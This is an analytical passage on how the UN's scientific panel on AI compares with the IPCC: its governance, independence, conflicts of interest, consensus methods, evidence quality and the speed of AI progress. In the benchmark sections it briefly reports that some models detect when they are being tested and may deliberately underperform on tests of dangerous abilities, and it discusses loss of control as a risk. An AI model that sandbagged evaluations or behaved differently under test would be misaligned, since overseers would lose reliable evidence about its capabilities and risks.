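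The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a bigger role for working groups, which would have published their own reports twice a year. A central committee of experts would have based the annual report's summary on those reports. This structure is closer to the IPCC's separate volumes and synthesis report. The resolution does not forbid it, and leaves open whether people from outside the panel can join a working group. If each group recruited twenty or thirty outsiders, the panel would have something like the reach of an IPCC author team.

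So far the members have a weaker tool, the right to consult outside experts "informally". Bengio said in June that the panel might set up a mechanism for this, though it had not yet done so. The resolution does not require the members to publish what outsiders tell them, whereas the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments.

The choice of outside experts the members consult could matter as much as the choice of members. Candidates for the panel had to disclose their conflicts of interest, and no more than two members can come from the same country or employer, but neither rule covers people whom the members consult informally. In June, the European Union asked the co-chairs how they would keep these contacts transparent and free of bias. If the members rely heavily on outside experts, the balance among the 40 will be a much weaker guide to whose views went into a report.

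## Independent of whom: governments, companies and the UN itself

Resolution 79/325 makes independence a guiding principle of the UN AI panel but doesn't specify from whom. Governments, technology companies and the UN itself all have a stake in what the 40 members write, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others. For example, keeping diplomats away from a draft doesn't remove the conflict of interest if its author works for a company that sells the systems under review.

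### How governments gave up a plenary

Diplomats began discussing the panel's terms in January 2025 and had gone through five drafts by mid-July, according to the timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The drafts show which forms of government influence the diplomats considered and dropped.

The "zero draft" of 19 March, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced with paragraph-by-paragraph comments (ICC, 2025), would have divided the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers, eight from each of the UN's five regional groups, to contribute to the reports. The advisers would have served in a personal capacity, but governments would have elected them.

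The next draft, in May, came much closer to the IPCC. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that governments would have met twice a year in a new "Plenary on AI" to discuss the panel's work and give input. They would also have elected half of the committee that appointed the experts. This arrangement was still much weaker than the IPCC's plenary, but it would have given a government unhappy with the panel's direction a regular place to complain and a say in who chose the next members.

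The June draft replaced the Plenary on AI, proposed less than three weeks earlier, with one General Assembly meeting a year, at which the panel would report on its work and "hear views". It also added the principle of independence and required reports to be non-prescriptive.

| Draft (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Where governments would discuss the panel's work, besides the Global Dialogue |
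|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Nowhere |
| Rev 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments | A Plenary on AI, twice a year |
| Rev 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a list; the General Assembly appoints | One General Assembly meeting a year |
| Rev 3, 24 June | As in Rev 2 | Up to two General Assembly meetings a year |
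| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 2, but with no mention of government nominations | As in Rev 3 |
| Final text, 26 August | As in Rev 2, with government nominations restored | As in Rev 3 |

Developing and richer countries disagreed over this kind of channel, as they did over nominations. According to Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, they wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance. This is one side's account, and "tenuous" may understate what the bloc wanted. The drafts don't show which country proposed what, but they fit the account, since a link to governments appeared in May and was gone in June.

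Both camps may have had practical motives as well as principles. A country with hundreds of AI researchers can expect some of them to be heard on any expert panel, whoever picks it, while a country with very few has to rely more on its diplomats.

Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation that campaigns for openness, also disliked the June draft. It had welcomed the appointment committee as an improvement and called the new draft "a clear regression". Its criticism was reasonable, because governments' half of the committee would have limited the Secretary-General's discretion. Abolishing the committee made the panel more independent of governments but less independent of the UN.

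Governments later regained a little influence over nominations. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General was to consider nominations from member states "and other nominations". The July draft dropped the clause, and the final text restored it only for member states.

A less conspicuous change, to the review clause, may matter more. Under the draft of 4 June, governments would have reviewed the panel when they reviewed the Global Digital Compact. UN General Assembly negotiators rewrote the clause in the draft of 24 June so that governments could decide whether the panel's terms of reference continued. The panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, a few months before the session at which governments may decide this. Members who want the panel to survive will have a reason not to offend too many governments in that report, even though no government can edit it.

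Governments have therefore kept control over the panel's existence but not over its text. The resolution gives them no part in drafting or approving the panel's reports, and the panel states in its preliminary report that it had "full discretion" over the content. Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, nevertheless call it unclear whether states filter the reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. Their point about timing is better founded, since the panel has to publish in time for a meeting whose date governments set.

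### Who writes the rules

The member governments of the IPCC and of IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, write each organisation's rules of procedure in plenary. These rules cover conflicts of interest, how authors prepare reports, and how the organisation makes decisions. The UN AI panel started with almost no such rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for it and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

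The panel's leaders, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, have to write the rules and then administer them. At the IPCC, the Bureau administers rules that governments wrote.

In practice, a large part of the panel's independence from governments is that it can change a procedure that isn't working without waiting for 195 of them to agree. This is useful for a body that reports every year. The drawback is that nobody outside the panel has agreed to the rules. A member who loses an argument over a draft has no higher body to appeal to, and a government that dislikes a finding can say that the leadership made up the procedure as it went along.

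Publishing the panel's rules would answer much of this. But in July 2026, Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report didn't explain how members decide on content when they disagree. According to the report, members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in about three months. That pace may explain why they gave procedure less priority, but readers still need to know how members decided to include a disputed sentence.

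### Company employees on the panel

Governments found it much easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Industry pays for much AI research, and Oweke argues that this tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from studying AI's effects on society. Even so, the UN General Assembly negotiators changed the rule on conflicts of interest twice. The zero draft required candidates to disclose their interests, the draft of 4 June only "encouraged" them to, and three weeks later disclosure became compulsory again.

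The final rule requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date, but it doesn't bar anyone from the panel. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

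A count like this leaves out large differences between members. According to AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026), Joëlle Barral is a senior research director at Google DeepMind, which competes to build the most capable models. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. Both work for companies with a commercial interest in the panel's findings, but Barral's work is closer to the questions governments most want answered.

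The count also leaves out Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, because the bank is Russian. Sberbank's group develops the GigaChat language models, which appear in the preliminary report's references. The bank is also state-owned, so his affiliation raises the problem of independence from both companies and governments.

There is a good argument for having company scientists on the panel. ICC pointed out in its comments on the zero draft that many breakthroughs in AI come from the private sector, and that the panel would need people who understood them. ICC represents business and has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is true. United Nations University (2025) similarly recommended that scientific bodies use private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. A panel of only academics would know less about unreleased models, though company employees may not be free to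 share what they know.

The four company employees can't outvote the other 36 members. The risk is greater in the small working groups, where one well-informed employee could heavily influence a passage about their own industry, even without bad intent. Panel membership is unpaid, so these members still depend on their companies for their salaries. A rule against writing about one's own employer would partly address this while still letting the other members ask them questions.

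The IPCC has more safeguards for such cases. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 on the recommendation of the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies that had reviewed its procedures in 2010. Authors' disclosures are confidential, but according to Tucker and colleagues a standing committee reviews them. Other bodies are more open. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.

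The UN General Assembly did not specify who should examine the UN AI panel's disclosures or what should happen when someone finds a problem. The rules for UN experts on mission partly fill this gap, at least for business stakes, but someone still has to notice the conflict. Tucker and colleagues propose creating a standing committee, with rules on when members must withdraw, and publishing every member's declaration. The committee alone would make the panel's safeguards roughly equal to the IPCC's, and publishing the declarations would make them stronger.

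That would be justified, because the two bodies face different pressures. AI researchers often work for the companies they study, or use figures that only those companies can produce, whereas climate scientists don't usually work for oil companies or depend on them for temperature records. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues object that the report itself relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel may have had little choice, since its mandate is to review existing research, but it could mark which findings rest on a company's own tests.

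### Donors with a stake in AI

The panel also depends on outside money, since the resolution gave it no new budget. In an exchange the UN published, a South African journalist told Guterres that "there are no resources", and Guterres said he expected "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, and acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without them.

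In June 2025 negotiators added a requirement that contributions be public "in the interest of full transparency". The preliminary report barely meets it. Tucker and colleagues note that the report names the donors but does not state amounts or conditions, or separate money from other help. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the Omidyar fund contributed much more than Spain.

The fund is more of a worry than the three governments, partly because the governments can be weighed against one another and partly because the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group, has a financial interest in AI. The network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Anthropic's systems are among those the panel has to assess, and the preliminary report cites the company's own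 account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI.

A shareholder's interest could push the panel either way. A stern warning about advanced AI might lead to regulation that costs Anthropic money, or it might help a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. Omidyar money is also common in this field. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, has also received some and disclosed this beneath the article.

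Two months later, the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation of the panel's donors, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is usually weaker than a job at the company, and a conflict of interest doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues had likewise stressed that their complaint about disclosure was not evidence of capture.

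The Byline Times article damages the UN's main defence. In its FAQ, the UN relies on members serving in a personal capacity and disclosing their interests to keep the panel impartial. But disclosure can reassure the public only if the public can read it, and in July the panel had published no members' declarations. Readers of the article therefore could not easily check whether a given tie was serious or trivial. This is also bad for the members, particularly those with nothing to hide.

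Tucker and colleagues also propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a donor's money to a particular piece of work. This seems sensible but incomplete. A pool with one dominant donor would still depend on that donor, so the amount each donor gives would also have to be public.

### The UN's digital office

Bengio has described the panel as independent even of the UN, but its members work within a UN body, and UN staff organise their meetings, raise their money and help write their reports.

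Governments had reasons to limit the role of these staff. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for shrinking donations, lobby governments to extend their own mandates, and interpret the rules to suit themselves. According to Oweke, governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help. They were also unwilling to put the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

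The drafts again support this account. The zero draft named that office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO as sources of staff. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that negotiators removed all three names in June 2025. The final text asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of many agencies.

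The digital office coordinated the secretariat anyway. The preliminary report lists 21 people who supported the panel. Nine of them, including the head of the secretariat, Amandeep Gill, come from the digital office, and five come from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. So two-thirds of the staff work for the three bodies whose names governments had deleted. This broke no rule, because governments deleted the names without forbidding the bodies' involvement. The UN may also have had few alternatives, as these are the parts of it that know most about AI.

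The panel has some protection from UN influence. The United Nations says that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Three people from United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and wording, and to their university on administrative matters. The preliminary report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views.

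This protects the wording better than the rest of the panel's work. The drafting staff must still share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat, and the people who handle fundraising all come from the digital office. The UN also says the secretariat's role includes "substantive support" if the panel asks for it, which is more than the administrative help that Oweke says governments had in mind.

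The panel may often turn to secretariat officials for advice, because most members are unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure and have to invent their own working methods while holding down other jobs. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the UN digital office that staffs it has its own policy mandate. The office promotes international cooperation on AI, so it would presumably welcome a finding that countries can't manage AI alone. That finding may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if the panel's staff had no stake in it.

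### Credible to scientists and legitimate to governments

Oweke thinks a body like this has to satisfy both scientists and governments. Scientists will find it credible if its methods are rigorous and it can publish results that governments dislike. Governments will see it as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and understands conditions in their countries. Too much government involvement harms the science, but governments may ignore a body that shuts them out.

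At the IPCC, scientists write the chapters and governments approve the summaries. This arrangement has kept both groups involved since 1988, so scientific independence and government involvement can be compatible. But the approval process is slow and can remove some findings from a summary.

While governments were still negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a lighter arrangement in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative submitted to the UN. An advisory council would have reviewed the annual report and been able to add footnotes, recording objections without removing the disputed sentences. This would have given governments some ownership of the report, though footnotes could have outnumbered findings on contentious pages. The council would also have approved the final report, which would have brought back much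 of the IPCC's difficulty.

Governments disagree about what makes a panel legitimate, which makes it hard to treat credibility and legitimacy as opposites. Developing countries wanted a channel for their views. The European Union tied legitimacy to independence, so it might have found a panel with a plenary less legitimate. The United States objected to the UN taking on the subject at all, and better procedures wouldn't change that. No level of government involvement would have satisfied all of them.

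Many of the panel's problems don't involve this trade-off. Publishing the rules of procedure, the members' interests and the size of each donation would make the panel more credible to scientists without taking anything away from governments. Oweke, who negotiated for a stronger link to governments, and Tucker and colleagues, who worry about influence from states as well as companies, all want the panel to be more open about how it works.

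Control over the text is harder to share, and in June 2025 governments chose to leave it to the UN AI panel. If a powerful government rejects one of the panel's findings, the members can't reply that the government approved the wording. They will have to defend the finding with their evidence and methods, and if members' interests or donors' money were kept secret, that government could easily change the subject.

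## What each body means by consensus, and the evidence behind it

Members of the UN AI panel can defend a finding more easily when more researchers already accept it. "Consensus" can mean agreement among researchers, among a report's authors, or among governments, and any of these can exist without the others.

### Three kinds of agreement

Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. It doesn't require a vote or a signed statement. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops, which were intensely controversial in the 1990s and 2000s. Decades of studies in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science then converged on the conclusion that approved crops are no riskier to health than conventional ones. People still argue about these crops, but now often about ethics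 and economics.

Agreement among authors is easier to reach, since a limited number of people only have to settle on a text they can all accept. They may do this by reporting what most researchers think, or by choosing words vague enough to cover a disagreement. Agreement among governments shows that a statement is politically acceptable, but is weak evidence that it is true.

| Who agrees | IPCC | UN AI panel |
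|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | Authors report how far they agree, using a fixed scale | Members report it in ordinary language |
| The report's authors | Yes, through discussion | Yes, as a "broad consensus" |
| Governments | Yes, on every line of a summary | No |

Neither body can create agreement among researchers just by publishing a report. Bommasani separates evidence synthesis, the gathering and organising of what studies show, from consensus formation, in which researchers debate their differences and agree where they can. Before the UN AI panel existed, Bommasani found that the AI field had no established process for forming consensus. The panel has probably not filled this gap, because agreement among its 40 members does not by itself change what thousands of other researchers think.

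Velasco and colleagues think there is no scientific consensus yet on what AI is or what impact it can have. That seems right for the big questions but too sweeping for narrower ones. For example, hardly any researcher would dispute that language models can state falsehoods fluently.

### How the IPCC grades its findings

IPCC authors apply two scales to individual findings, the first of which is for confidence. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine these two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

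The second scale is for likelihood, and authors use it when they can estimate a probability. Its main terms are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The Sixth Assessment's findings on sea level use both scales. Its first volume, published in 2021, calls it virtually certain that the global average sea level will keep rising this century. For very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres above the 1995 to 2014 average by 2100, with medium confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so there could be as much as a one-in-three chance that the rise falls outside that range. The volume adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out, because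 scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets might break up.

This is very useful to someone planning a sea wall, because they know that the sea will rise, roughly how much to expect, and that a far worse outcome is possible but poorly understood.

The scales still depend on the authors' judgement, and readers can easily confuse "high confidence" with "very likely". The scales' main advantage is that they let authors agree on a statement without hiding their disagreements. For example, two scientists who expect different amounts of sea-level rise can both accept that the evidence for 2 metres is limited. Bommasani explains that IPCC authors who cannot reach consensus use this graded language to describe the uncertainty, and may also set out competing interpretations.

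### How the UN AI panel made its preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". This is normal for a committee, but readers cannot tell which points were disputed or how many members disputed them.

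The report has no scale for confidence or likelihood, and it doesn't define the everyday words it uses to hedge, such as "may" and "likely". It says, for instance, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One reader could take that to mean a 1% chance and another a 50% chance. Miailhe had wanted an AI panel to state its certainty more precisely than the IPCC does, but so far the UN AI panel has been less precise.

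The members sometimes describe disagreement in detail. On jobs, they cite an American study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. They compare it with Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They take the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. They may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so age could explain some of the difference.

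An outside reviewer might have raised this. The members describe no outside review before publication, and they call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that most of the consultation was still to come. They had about three months of mostly online meetings for all their work. The IPCC's two main rounds of review alone normally take at least sixteen weeks.

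The preliminary report shows signs of haste, with an executive summary that doesn't always match the chapters. According to the summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding covers only the United States. The summary also credits automated laboratories with speeding up materials discovery more than tenfold, but the chapters describe a tenfold increase in the data these laboratories produce, which doesn't necessarily make discovery ten times as fast.

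Some references don't support the sentences they follow. The members cite the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, for a statement about how countries measure their capacity to govern AI. They cite a paper on whether AI models memorise computer code for a statement that synthetic media makes it hard to recognise authentic content. These look like numbering errors, and none of them overturns a main finding. But checking references is a large part of a reviewer's job, and a government that wants to dismiss the report could use such mistakes as a reason.

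### What the members found and left open

The central warning from members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. They base the claim about capabilities partly on benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Meanwhile, methods for testing safety remain underdeveloped, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

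They also found that a few companies and countries dominate the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models.

The members conclude that AI helps most where people have prepared for it. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This worked because a care network was already there to treat the patients. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in maths practice by 48%, but the students who used it underperformed in a later assessment. A version that gave guided hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance.

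The report often describes risks and harms in specific terms too. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. In experiments on political persuasion, extra training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

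The members then list areas in which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- how AI will affect the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemical and biological technologies
- the energy, water and minerals that AI uses, which nobody measures in a standard way
- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to disposal
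- whether the rules and other instruments for governing AI work in practice
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

This list is one of the most useful parts of the report because governments can use it to see where to be wary of confident advice and where to fund research. But it omits loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Although the members offer the list only as examples, loss of control is among the most disputed questions in the field, and they discuss it at length elsewhere without separating what researchers have observed from what some researchers expect.

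New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Bengio himself distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. The next annual report would be much clearer if it marked each statement about loss of control as either known or extrapolated.

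The members' public statements also differ in emphasis. When the report came out, Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Asked at the September event about former AI company employees who had predicted human extinction, Barral of Google DeepMind called "investing in fear" unhelpful. Ressa, the other co-chair, objected to a debate that treats AI's dangers as either existential or unimportant. These views are compatible, but the phrase "broad consensus" doesn't show how far apart the members are.

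In a response to the report, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the definition of AI that the members agreed on, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the UN AI panel's definition doesn't mention objectives. Salvaggio argues that the members were trying to be neutral but made a political choice, because their definition leaves out the people who build AI and are responsible for it.

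The criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report. The members write that design and deployment decisions are the main cause of harm from AI-driven persuasion, a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval. They also note that many important decisions "sit inside private firms". Still, the definition shows how authors can reach agreement by being vague. A computer scientist and a philosopher can both accept "perceive, learn and act" while disagreeing about whether any machine perceives anything.

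### Why climate evidence is easier to assess

Climate scientists can debate the same observations. Several research groups publish global temperature records, which anyone can compare. Modelling centres around the world also run the same experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, using the same assumptions about emissions. When their projections differ, scientists can look for the cause in the models.

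*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, recommends doing something similar for AI by comparing several models of the same risk. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in those answers. If they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most.

Checking such models against reality is much harder. As Jackson and colleagues point out, insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that researchers model haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, but such tests don't validate the whole chain of events from a capable system to a disaster.

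The preliminary report gives a very wide range even for economic forecasts, which are an easier case. One economist estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In another paper's scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages collapse. Each figure depends on the assumptions chosen for it, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how uncertain the future is.

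The members also cite a study that comes closer to the climate scientists' method, in which economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters answered questions about the same scenarios. The economists' median forecast was productivity growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between experts who assumed the same progress in AI but expected different effects on the economy. Governments could learn more from additional studies like this than from the same number of separate forecasts.

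Benchmarks are the closest thing AI has to climate science's shared temperature record, but once the best models score almost 100% on a test, it can't show which of them is better. Models may also have been trained on the answers, or may deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities. Companies own much of the other evidence, and the members write that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

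### What the reference list shows

The preliminary report has 386 numbered references, although some works appear two or three times. Many are strong, including randomised trials and papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *The Lancet*. More than 40, about one in nine, are preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. That is a smaller share than the field's reputation would suggest.

The company sources are more of a problem. The members write that "AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive. They support their claim about the rapid spread of AI with an OpenAI "company communication" that accompanied a private funding round of 110 billion dollars. A company raising money has a reason to make its growth look impressive. The claims may well be true, but readers who see only a citation number won't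 realise where they come from.

In a worse passage, on healthcare, the members report that an unnamed AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Their source is an article in the magazine *Scientific Computing World*, whose web address shows that the assistant is a Sber Health product that runs on GigaChat. The group that makes GigaChat employs the panel member Neznamov, though this doesn't show that he wrote the passage or asked for it. The report should have named the product, and a magazine article is weak evidence that one company's medical software is more accurate than another's.

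The IPCC's rules would have excluded some of these sources. IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use other literature, such as government and company reports, but have an extra responsibility to check its quality. Newspapers and magazines generally do not count as valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs or personal communications of results.

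A panel that applied these rules strictly to AI could say little about the newest models, because developers describe them mainly in their own reports and blog posts. The panel would do better to keep such sources and label them. Bommasani notes that public health already has a system for this, GRADE, which reviewers use to score evidence before policymakers rely on it. The UN AI panel could adopt a simpler version that distinguishes a company's claim about itself from a result that outsiders have reproduced.

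### Whether consensus understates risk

Some researchers worry that more caution about evidence would make a panel slow to recognise serious dangers. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI risk, but thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. They also said its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. The participants were experts in AI, cybersecurity and risk, not climate science, so their view of the IPCC's record isn't strong evidence by itself.

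At least one clear case supports them. In 2007 the IPCC's Fourth Assessment projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The projection left out any future speeding-up of ice flow into the sea, because the scientists thought the research was too immature to quantify it. The report stated this openly, but many readers probably remembered only the numbers. The omission came from the scientists' own caution, so removing governments from the process wouldn't have prevented it.

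The same assessment also made the opposite mistake. Its second volume claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, based on a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The date was badly wrong, as the IPCC had to admit in 2010, and this one sentence in a very long volume helped people who wanted to dismiss all of climate science. The claim had passed the IPCC's review, which is a reason to doubt that review alone would protect the UN AI panel from similar errors.

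The workshop's worry about government pressure applies less to the UN AI panel, since governments don't approve its text. Jackson and colleagues also expect AI developers to present their systems' risks conservatively, a problem that is harder to avoid when developers supply so much of the evidence. Yet the preliminary report hardly plays down catastrophe, and Tucker and colleagues criticised it for overemphasising the subject. Because the report doesn't grade its evidence, it is difficult to say whether Tucker and colleagues or the panel's members are right about how much emphasis catastrophe deserves.

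The Sixth Assessment included a 2-metre rise in sea level but marked it as low confidence, so it neither left out the possibility because the evidence was weak nor presented it as a forecast. The UN AI panel could treat loss of control the same way. It couldn't yet give reliable probabilities, because models of AI risk are hard to validate, but the IPCC's confidence scale doesn't require them. Members would only have to say how much evidence there is for each step of the argument and how far researchers agree about it.

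## Yearly reports and the speed of AI

Grading evidence and checking drafts take time, and the UN AI panel has far less of it than the IPCC. According to Oweke, an assessment cycle, in which a body produces one full set of reports, lasts six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. The UN AI panel has to report every year and may publish thematic briefs in between. This schedule may leave too little time for proper review and still be too slow to keep governments up to date.

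### What the IPCC does with its time

Between full assessments, the IPCC publishes special reports on narrower subjects, which are the closest it comes to a quick answer. The best known, on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, took 34 months from request to approval:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Governments at the Paris climate conference ask for a report by 2018 |
| April 2016 | The IPCC's plenary agrees to produce it |
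| October 2016 | The plenary approves the outline |
| July to September 2017 | Experts review the first draft |
| January to February 2018 | Experts and governments review the second draft |
| June to July 2018 | Governments comment on the final draft of the summary |
| October 2018 | Governments approve the summary, in Incheon, South Korea |

Ten of those months had passed before governments approved an outline. The UN AI panel skips this stage, since its members decide for themselves how to carry out their mandate. It could therefore finish a report most of a year faster than the IPCC without cutting any review.

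The other two years are harder to cut. Reviewers sent in more than 42,000 comments on the 1.5°C report, and the authors had to respond to all of them. If the UN AI panel received that many, each of its 40 members would have over a thousand to answer, on top of a regular job. Oweke calls the IPCC's cycles "infamously long" but thinks the extensive review they allow makes the final reports stand up to scientific scrutiny.

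The long lead time also gave researchers a chance to produce new evidence. When governments asked for the report, few studies had compared 1.5°C of warming with 2°C. Scientists who wanted to fill that gap had until May 2018 to get a paper accepted in time for the report. The UN AI panel's list of open questions could encourage research in the same way, but a study begun in response to the list in July 2026 is unlikely to be ready for the next report, in May 2027.

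Climate scientists can also take several years over an assessment. The planet warms by 0.1 to 0.2°C in six or seven years, so a government relying on the previous assessment will usually have the physical science about right.

### How much AI changes in a year

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study which found that the length of the software tasks leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The length therefore grows about threefold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

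If these trends held, the tasks would become longer by the following factors:

| Doubling time | In one year | In 34 months, as for the 1.5°C report | In six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 | 29 | 1,200 |
| 4 months | 8 | 360 | 260,000 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 700 | 1 million |

The last column illustrates how badly an IPCC cycle would suit AI, but it isn't a forecast. A one-hour task made 260,000 times longer would take a person about 130 years of full-time work, which nobody could measure. The trend could also stop. According to the United Nations' transcript, Bengio told journalists in July that there was no evidence of a plateau but that companies might "hit a wall" the following month.

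Task length is also easy to misread. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The hours are therefore human hours, and the model may finish much sooner. The best models reached about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, but on newer and harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

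A system that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which a lot of work doesn't have. Task length doesn't translate directly into effects on society either. For example, AI that can complete tasks ten times as long won't necessarily cause ten times as many people to lose their jobs.

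Other measures in the preliminary report show rapid progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into an index, which has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

Some of the preliminary report's figures were soon out of date. METR's November doubling time was outside the range the members gave in July. The members had also reported that AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks, though they warned that models had improved since those tests. By November, METR had found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Someone who relied on the July report that autumn would have known that AI was improving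 but underestimated how capable it had become.

### The evidence dilemma

Faster reports are useful only if there is new evidence to put in them. The members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists.

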